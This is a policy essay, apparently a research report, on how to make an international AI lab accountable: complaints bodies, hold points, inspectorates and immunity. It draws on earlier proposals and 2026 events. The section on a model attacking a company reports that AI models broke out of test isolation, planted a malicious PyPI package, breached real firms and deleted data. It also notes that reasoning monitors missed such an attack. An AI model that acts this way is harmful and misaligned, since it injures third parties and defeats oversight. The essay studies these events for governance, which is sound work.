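*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, compares four kinds of institution without recommending one. One of these, the AI Safety Project, would resemble CERN and ITER. It would bring leading researchers together, give them large amounts of computing power and let them study companies' models to find ways of making AI reliable and hard to misuse. The companies would still own those models. Governments would probably lead the project along with AI companies and civil society groups, and it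 would not have to be a treaty organization.

Ho and colleagues also described a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies modelled partly on the vaccine alliance Gavi. It would buy or build advanced systems for countries that commercial developers serve poorly. More speculatively, it could hold powerful AI on behalf of many states and use it defensively, for example to fix security holes in infrastructure.

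They acknowledged that companies might refuse to give a separate safety project access to their models, since researchers could copy the models or work out how to reproduce them. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most dangerous systems. They saw a different problem with the Collaborative, because AI powerful enough to defend against other AI would be risky to share with a large group of states.

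Ho and colleagues described accountability only in terms of functions and did not set out voting rules for either lab. They assigned compliance monitoring to a separate Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards and might inspect large data centres. They had national developers in mind and did not discuss whether the same inspectors should visit the Collaborative.

### A European lab under political control

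The most complete plan for running a lab is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by a Brussels think tank. It estimates that the lab would need €30–35 billion over three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. The EU, national governments and private partners would pay. The first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, probably joined by the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

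A board of political representatives, one from each member state, would have the final say. It would appoint and dismiss the executive director, admit new members and approve major decisions to scale up or release models. Voting power could depend partly on each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Companies could advise but would not vote. Petropoulos and colleagues preferred politicians to scientists because they expected governments to try to influence the lab anyway and wanted them to do so openly.

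Two expert boards would report to the political board. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the lab was keeping to its purpose and publish parts of the results, free from management's influence. Its members would propose their own successors, subject to the political board's approval. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on expanding programmes and releasing models, and would audit how well the lab followed its safety rules. These powers are useful because the experts could audit the lab without waiting for a complaint. But neither expert board could block a decision, and the political board would operate "without formal external oversight". Like the World Bank's Inspection Panel, the experts would have little defence against the board they reported to if its governments were determined to release a model.

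The blueprint includes a plan for tightening oversight as AI improves. The lab would agree in advance on thresholds that would trigger new checks, such as more scrutiny before a release or stricter vetting of staff. This is sensible because governments negotiate badly during a crisis. However, the political board would approve this plan too, and nothing in the blueprint would prevent the board from later raising a threshold that had become inconvenient.

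The proposed legal basis may do more for accountability than the expert boards would. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a joint undertaking, a type of EU body designed for public-private research, which the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. They chose it largely for speed and flexibility. EuroHPC, a joint undertaking for supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed, while a new treaty organization could take years to set up.

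A person injured by a lab set up as an EU joint undertaking could sue it, because the lab would not have the UN's sweeping immunity. The EU's courts, which annulled the freeze on Yassin Kadi's assets, can annul unlawful acts of EU bodies and award damages for harm those bodies cause. But the courts are slow, as Kadi found, and outsiders can usually challenge only decisions that affect them directly. The European Court of Auditors already reports on joint undertakings every year.

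### Intelsat and the American majority

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) starts from what the United States would accept. Intelsat was the organization through which states jointly owned a global network of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. Members invested in the network, paid to use it and shared the returns. COMSAT, a private company set up under a 1962 American law, managed the system and hired other firms to develop the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

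Each country's share of the votes was based on its expected use of the network, estimated from telephone traffic. The United States had 60.1 percent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. It could therefore block any decision, but on fourteen important matters it also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 percent of the votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. For a few of those matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if there was still no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so with their support the United States could then act even if all the Europeans objected. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

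The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate. Under the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40 percent, and COMSAT had to hand over management by 1979. Members privatized Intelsat in 2001, after competition had eroded its business and the Cold War had ended.

Intelsat shows that a country with a large technological lead will sometimes share control, but the circumstances were favourable. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and armed forces could build their own satellites. Everyone also expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States was trading away influence it would probably have lost anyway. Forethought acknowledges that AGI would matter far more to armed forces, and that the United States might refuse such a trade if its lead were growing.

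Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, proposes a project based on this governance model. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to the chip supply, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would own the AI models, hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to build them, and pay its investors a return. Members could train models outside the project with more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, only if they had its permission and accepted oversight.

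The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other founding members would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would be reserved for countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Countries would have votes in proportion to their equity, and companies would have none. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the principles it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

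The two-thirds vote would constrain the United States less than it appears to. If only the founders had votes, the American share would be 52 out of 67, or 78 percent. If the reserved equity also carried votes, it would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5 percent, still just over two-thirds. Until other countries bought in, the only real limit would be the separate requirement that the founders agree (six out of nine on the suggested list). The draft treaty at the end of the note omits this requirement, perhaps by mistake.

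The note's most original checks are technical. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), split them among the founders and require two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Neither check depends on courts or treaty lawyers. If one founder could use a kill switch alone, it would have more power to stop work than any outsider had in the seven cases, but it could also threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated argument. The draft treaty does not mention kill switches or split weights.

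### Complaints, staff, immunity and the power to stop

| Proposal | Complaints from outsiders | Staff protection | Immunity | Who could stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | No procedure | None; prison for breaching secrecy | Not mentioned | The lab itself, if it cannot prove safety |
| Joint labs described by Ho and colleagues | No procedure | None | Not mentioned | Not specified |
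| "CERN for AI", by Petropoulos and colleagues | No special body, but EU courts | Whistleblower protections, without details | Limited by EU law | The political board; experts only advise |
| "Intelsat for AGI", by Forethought | No procedure | None | Not mentioned | Founding governments, through kill switches |

The European plan's only provision for staff is whistleblower protection. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, the web edition of the blueprint, lists it among the transparency tools the lab should adopt, along with public safety assessments and disclosure of what its models can do, even during training. It adds that hiding information without a clear security reason could end a research programme. The plan includes no tribunal to protect an employee who reports such concealment, although staff of EU bodies can normally take employment disputes to the EU's courts.

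These gaps are understandable in short policy papers that were not meant to be charters. Yet the papers do cover chip exports, voting shares and encryption. They address theft and the risk of one member seizing the project for itself, but give little attention to people the lab might harm while all its members were satisfied. The papers' failure to discuss immunity also matters because the founders of a treaty lab would need an agreement with the host country, and such agreements usually include immunity.

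Having private companies train the models, as in Forethought's plan, could allow more outside oversight, because regulators and courts could normally still hold those companies to account. The Indian company that ran the Tata Mundra plant, for example, did not share the IFC's immunity. But the founders could prevent this by extending the lab's privileges to contractors, so outsiders would have to check the terms.

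### What governments have founded

Only one of the official steps taken in 2026 has produced a treaty organization, and it is not a lab. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, and the organization is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described its purpose as international cooperation and the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI.

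China ratified the agreement in November. Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun then said that the organization had 38 founding members and would focus on practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*). Guo said China was taking the lead in ratifying, so the organization probably still needs other members to ratify.

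The official reports of the signing give no voting rules and do not mention a complaints procedure. This hardly matters for an organization that runs training courses, but treaty organizations often take on new work. If WAICO later built or hosted AI models, any immunity its members had granted it as a forum for cooperation would also cover its work as a laboratory.

Europe is closer to having a lab. France, Germany and the European Commission are driving the European Frontier AI Initiative, which began at a summit in Berlin in November 2025 (European Commission, *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*). By January 2026 it had the support of 30 leading researchers and was due to launch in late March (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*). The Centre for Future Generations welcomed its ambition but listed agile governance among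 the choices still to get right (*Frontier AI initiative*).

The European Future AI Lab (EFAI) appears to be a late result of these proposals. Seven countries launched it in Paris in early December 2026, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). It will be a non-profit with public computing time and €800 million in private pledges over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and expects work to start in the second quarter of 2027.

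Neither report mentions a treaty. If EFAI becomes an ordinary non-profit under one country's law, that country's judges and inspectors could treat it like any other employer, and immunity would be much less of a problem. Governments can start a joint lab without creating a new international organization. But private donors will provide much of the money, so their influence over the lab's research needs watching.

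The Commission is also directly funding an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. In June it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to develop the model (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The usual rules for EU funding apply to the project.

Governments have also shown interest in the rival idea of an inspectorate. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. They have not yet founded such a body.

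### A joint lab or an outside inspectorate?

Some AI safety advocates consider a joint lab a distraction. They think enforcement and political will are missing, and that another research centre would supply neither. They would start with a treaty setting red lines that no developer may cross, then create a body like the IAEA to verify compliance. Existing companies would remain separate but would all face inspection. Nuclear control developed in roughly this way, since the IAEA's comprehensive inspections grew out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

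They also doubt that a new lab could catch up. Unless governments persuaded the leading companies to merge into it, which looks very unlikely, it would be one more competitor, and probably a weak one. Petropoulos and colleagues replied in January 2025 that money was becoming less decisive, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which produced a strong model with comparatively few resources. They thought new training methods gave latecomers a chance to catch up and that research on reliability could influence the whole field.

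DeepSeek's success is good evidence that a small lab can follow the leaders closely, but weaker evidence that it can overtake them. Even the €30–35 billion in the European blueprint, spread over three years, was well below the $80 billion Microsoft planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025 alone. EFAI has about a thirtieth of the blueprint's budget. The sceptics are probably right that EFAI will not lead with its present funding.

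However, a lab can improve safety without having the most advanced models. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers who study the inner workings of models need full access to them but may not need the newest ones. A public lab with older models could do this research and publish it, but it would have less influence over what the leading companies release, which is the advocates' main concern.

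Hausenloy and colleagues answer the inspectorate camp more directly, arguing that inspecting a finished system is too late if AI can become dangerous during training, so one institution must control the training itself. Forethought's related argument for an international project with a monopoly is that it could pause for months at a critical moment without a rival overtaking it. Both arguments work only if the monopoly holds, and enforcing a worldwide ban on other large training runs requires inspectors. MAGIC's member states would have to verify one another's compliance, so much of the proposed inspectorate would have to exist before the lab could do its job.

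Inspectorates also face difficulties. Ho and colleagues note that international standards take a long time to write, that AI changes fast, and that governments may fear cheating by others and the loss of their own secrets. Negotiators never agreed on a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. A joint lab might help, because states could get access to its technology in return for accepting inspection.

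The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposed combining an inspectorate with a joint lab. The inspectorate, the IAIA, would monitor computing power, and only countries that had made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of it. Restrictions on chip imports would enforce this. The lab, a "CERN for AI", would concentrate the training of frontier models in one facility and share the models under the inspectorate's supervision.

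An inspectorate is a better place to start than a joint lab. It needs much less money than a frontier lab and does not depend on companies giving up their businesses. It would be useful whether or not governments later built a lab together. If the lab came first and its immunity kept out national regulators, it might spend years with no outside inspector.

The two bodies in the combined plan would still need some independence from each other. If the same governments controlled both, they would be inspecting their own investment, and they might treat an unwelcome finding about the lab as the IFC's directors treated the one about Cambodian loans. An inspectorate with many more members than the lab would be harder to silence, because most of its governments would share the risks of a dangerous model without receiving any of the profits.

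## What an accountability system for an AI consortium would need

An inspectorate would visit a joint lab only from time to time, so someone would still have to hear complaints, protect staff who raise the alarm and read the lab's records between visits. The organizations in the seven cases have already tried most of the parts such a system would need, but they built them for harms that usually develop slowly and in the open.

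### Where the precedents fit and where they do not

An AI consortium would be in much the same legal position as existing treaty organizations, since the usual immunities would leave people it harmed with only the remedies its founders had set up. Its owners would be states, whose representatives would often have approved the project people were complaining about.

An AI consortium would also have a mission that could excuse shortcuts. World Bank staff hurried the Ugandan road through because they had to pay out the money within the fiscal year, and UN officials feared that paying cholera victims would discourage countries from sending troops. The consortium would have a better excuse than either if its founders had set it up to keep a dangerous technology out of worse hands, because every pause for a safety check would seem to help its rivals.

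The precedents fit AI less well because some of its harms can't be reversed. The Bank could pay displaced Ugandans for their land, late and imperfectly, but nobody can recall a powerful model once a thief has copied its weights. Compared with the Bank's case, a check beforehand is therefore much more useful and a later finding much less so.

There may also be nobody to complain before harm occurs, because a risk that falls on everybody gives no one in particular a reason to do so. The Inspection Panel accepts complaints about likely harm, but at least two affected people have to come forward. Villagers below a planned dam can see that it threatens them, whereas a company cannot tell that a model now in training will one day break into its network.

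Secrecy would also be tighter. Anyone could walk along the road to Fort Portal, but very few people can see into a data centre. A lab can use a model internally long before the public hears of it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a new model may already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation.

Finally, the precedents are slow for a field in which developers replace their models within months. A complaint to the Panel takes a little over a year to produce an approved action plan, and the Cambodian borrowers waited more than four years for the IFC board's answer.

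An AI lab is easier to investigate than a road project in one respect, because models that work as agents leave transcripts of what they did. When Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, looked for break-ins by its models in 2026, it could search about 481 million transcripts. The Bank's missions to Uganda had nothing comparable, and two of them failed to find evidence of abuse that was taking place. But transcripts help only if investigators are allowed to read them and tell others what they contain.

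### Secret evidence: METR at Anthropic

In 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

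Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. The main evidence they could publish was an index that combines many benchmark scores. It had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR also relied on unpublished evidence.

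METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. It had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

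The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show why this matters. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was not false, but the private version would have left a reader more worried. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

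On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that promises confidentiality, and asked for a copy by 11 December. In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that getting a report at all required redactions, but urged Congress to subpoena the company.

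Byrne's distinction is right, and a consortium would be better able than a company to ignore it. A company has to go to court to fight a subpoena, but a consortium whose archives were inviolable, like the UN's, would not.

Outsiders can review some subjects despite secrecy. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That report examined whether AI agents might act against their developers. The November assessment examined how fast a company was progressing and why, and the evidence for that nearly shows others how to make the same progress. A consortium would probably publish a good deal about its models' misbehaviour but very little about its rate of progress.

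The party under review should not decide alone what to remove from the published report. A charter could give that decision to a judge with a security clearance, who would ask whether publication would help a rival or an attacker, not just whether the information was secret. The reviewers would send the full text to an outside regulator and to a few cleared legislators in each member state. The public would get the conclusions and a list of what the judge had removed. METR's table is a good model for this list. In an earlier case, METR (2026) also read the unredacted version of a company report on the risk of sabotage by a Claude model and covered the redactions in its published review.

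### A design and its precedents

The rules below are one way of putting the parts together. The numbers are illustrative, and "precedent" refers to the seven cases.

| Part | Rule | Closest precedent | What has no precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints body | Anyone at risk in any country can complain; the body can investigate without a complaint and must rule on urgent matters within 14 days | The CAO's power to open its own investigations | Complaints about a danger that threatens nobody in particular |
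| Default rule | A finding takes effect after 30 days, or at once if urgent, unless the whole board votes against it | The Ombudsperson's reverse consensus | Applying the rule to findings against the organization itself |
| Staff reporting | Staff and contractors can go to a tribunal, and management must prove that it did not retaliate | The UN Dispute Tribunal and Ethics Office | A right to give secret evidence to an outside regulator |
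| Hold points | The lab needs permission before a large training run, before hazardous tests or internal use, and before anyone outside gets access | The French regulator's hold points at ITER | An agreed way of showing that a model is safe |
| Outside regulator and court | An inspectorate with more members than the lab grants permission; injured outsiders can sue in a court named in the charter | ITER's duty to obey French law; CERN's arbitrator | A regulator that answers mainly to states outside the lab |
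| Money and appointments | The complaints body gets a fixed share of the lab's budget; its heads serve one term and can never work for the lab | The Inspection Panel's single term and job ban | The fixed share |

The default rule would change the most. Under it, the IFC's directors could still have rewritten their policy for future loans, but they could not have set aside the CAO's findings on Cambodia by an ordinary vote, because any director who thought the findings sound could have kept them in force. A hostile member could use this power to obstruct the lab, but only after the complaints body had found a breach. A majority of the board could then take the finding to an arbitrator, as CERN and its host states can with their disputes, and the finding would stay in force until the arbitrator ruled. Founders might refuse to go this far, because the Ombudsperson's recommendations have only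 removed names from a sanctions list, whereas these findings could stop a project worth billions.

Hold points would be harder to apply to AI than to a reactor. A regulator can check whether a concrete slab will bear a reactor because engineers agree on how to calculate it, but there is no such agreement on how to test an AI model. Anthropic says that building tests that are representative of how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. For a machine that nobody had built before, ITER proposed proving safety in stages, and this would suit AI too. The lab could first give a model to a small group under close monitoring, then to more people, and the regulator would read the records from each stage before allowing the next.

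The rules on money and appointments would address complaints that METR's critics have already made. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a polemical but detailed blog post, argued that METR was too close to Anthropic and too small to check it, with about 35 employees against thousands. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those people. Gyges added that free use of models is worth money and that Anthropic could end it at any time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no shares in the company, among other conditions, but a rule about shares would not stop Anthropic from withdrawing free access.

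The social ties are hard to avoid in a small field, as they were among the physicists who reviewed CERN's collider. They did not stop METR from publishing an awkward notice about redactions. The more serious weakness is that access to the building depends on permission. The design would give the complaints body a right of access in the charter, which the lab's management could not withdraw. Half a percent of the budget in the European blueprint would give the body €50 million or more a year, several times what the CAO has.

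### A model under test attacks a company

The design can first be tested on real events. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had broken into three organizations during hacking tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In all four, it had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in a test environment built by an outside partner had left the model connected.

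In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with a disposable email address and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into the database of a real security company. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share a name with its fictional target. The model copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

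If a consortium had run these tests, the hold point before hazardous testing would probably have prevented all four incidents, because a regulator's engineer could have checked whether the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have been enough to prevent them. The check takes little work, and regulators are good at checks of this kind.

If the check failed, the complaints body could not wait for a letter from a victim. Under the design, it would search transcripts itself. The fourth incident dated from January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, after its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Staff found the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR, so the prospect of an outside reader helped even before METR had read anything.

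The complaints body would also re-examine Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. It withdrew that explanation after further experiments, in which researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real and Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It deserves credit for the correction, but a consortium that feared for its funding might have accepted the first explanation. METR will investigate the incidents under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The complaints body could work to a similar timetable, and it could issue an urgent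 finding to suspend all hacking tests in the meantime.

The victims would need the court because, if the consortium had full immunity, the security company could ask for compensation but could not compel the consortium to pay it. The Haitians were in the same position.

The design would do less to address the model's character. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this serious. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Regulators have no existing rule for judging whether 30 percent in an artificial test is good enough. Anthropic also tested new monitoring software on the incidents afterwards. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to conclude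 that nothing was real.

Outside testers, including regulators, should have to pass the same hold points as the lab when they run dangerous tests. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during testing in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

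### The board overrules its safety staff

In the next scenario, the lab's safety team reports that a finished model behaves recklessly in one test out of three. Management replies that the test is unrealistic. The board, which has promised its governments a launch, votes to release.

At CERN the matter would normally end there, because the safety unit answers to the Director-General. Under the design, the team could take its evidence to the complaints body the same day, and the release would wait up to 14 days for an urgent ruling. If the complaints body found that the release broke the lab's written safety rules, the board could go ahead only with a unanimous vote and the regulator's permission. If management suspended the team's leader, the tribunal could lift the suspension, as the UN's tribunal did within three weeks for Anders Kompass.

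A complaints body that checks whether a lab followed its safety rules works if those rules cover the danger. The CAO could judge only whether the IFC had followed its policies, and the dispute over Cambodia was about what those policies covered. Safety rules written this year will not mention a behaviour that models first show next year. The complaints body might then have to tell staff that they were probably right about the danger but that the lab had broken no rule.

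The regulator at the hold point does not have this problem, because the lab has to show that the model is safe enough, so nobody has to show a breach. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but did not think Anthropic's report supported it. The staff survey behind the report was small and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR could only publish these criticisms, whereas a regulator with a hold point could have sent the argument back and asked for a better one, as the French regulator did with ITER's radiation maps.

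Staff will sometimes be wrong, and some will use the procedure to continue an argument they lost on the merits. The resulting two-week delay is tolerable if the complaints body can dismiss weak objections quickly.

### The strongest member wants the model first

Forethought's plan would give the United States 52 percent of the shares, which raises the question of what happens if it wants a new model two months before the other members. It may have a good reason, since a model that finds software flaws is most useful to defenders before attackers get something similar. But the same model would help US intelligence services break into other countries' networks, including those of fellow members.

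Any access from outside the lab, even by a member state, would count as a release and have to pass a hold point. The regulator could allow early access for defence only if all members got it at the same time. The IAEA's Statute is a loose precedent, since it requires the agency's own inspectors to check that nuclear material in its custody serves no military purpose. The complaints body would keep a log of who had used the model and for what. The board could not waive any of these rules by majority vote, however the votes were distributed.

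These rules work against a member that asks first, but a host government could send police into the data centre without asking, or order a national company working for the lab to hand over the weights. Immunity forbids sending in police, but only protects the lab if the host's own officials respect it. Splitting the encryption keys among several governments, as Forethought suggests, protects a stored copy of the weights. It protects a running model much less, because its weights must be decrypted in a machine's memory. Kill switches held by other members would help more, if their governments were willing to use them against an ally.

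The design therefore handles this scenario worst. Reverse consensus would let a single small member preserve a finding against the strongest one, but small members depend on strong ones for trade and defence, so they may not use this power. Haiti never pressed its case against the UN. The rules could still make it impossible to pass off a seizure as ordinary business, and give the other founders clear grounds for cutting off money, chips and staff. None of the seven cases involved an owner that wanted the organization's product this badly.

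### Leaks, delay and neutrality

The most common objection to outside review is that every reviewer is another person who could leak. METR's practice suggests the risk is manageable. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes, and new employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. But METR (2026) also disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

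It is safer to keep the secrets inside the lab. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's staff now work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Six extra people using the lab's machines under its security add little to the risk its employees already pose. The complaints body and the regulator could both keep resident staff in the same way, as long as the lab could not read their notes.

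The objection about speed is stronger. If each of the three hold points took 30 days and none overlapped, they could delay a model by three months. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, three months brings as much progress as six months used to. Most of this delay is avoidable, because resident inspectors could follow the tests as they happened and be nearly ready to decide when the lab applied. At ITER, defective parts caused most of the delay that people were tempted to blame on the regulator. Some delay would remain, and a lab racing a careless rival might reasonably ask for a shorter hold in an emergency. The regulator could grant one and publish its reasons later. Governments can also reduce the disadvantage by applying the same hold points to private developers, which is easier to negotiate when some developers want it. White's letter to Byrne notes that Anthropic's chief executive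 called in September for companies to "pace the frontier".

The host country's regulator could destroy the lab's neutrality, and a host would have much more to gain from controlling an AI lab than France has from controlling ITER. The design therefore gives the hold points to an inspectorate with many members and sends disputes to an arbitrator. Members should be able to object to individual inspectors, as states can at the IAEA, but only for stated reasons, so that no member could remove the most experienced inspectors as Iran did in 2023. The charter would lift immunity only for the inspectorate's decisions and for injured outsiders' claims in the named court. The host's police, tax office and judges would have no more power over the lab than Switzerland's have over CERN.
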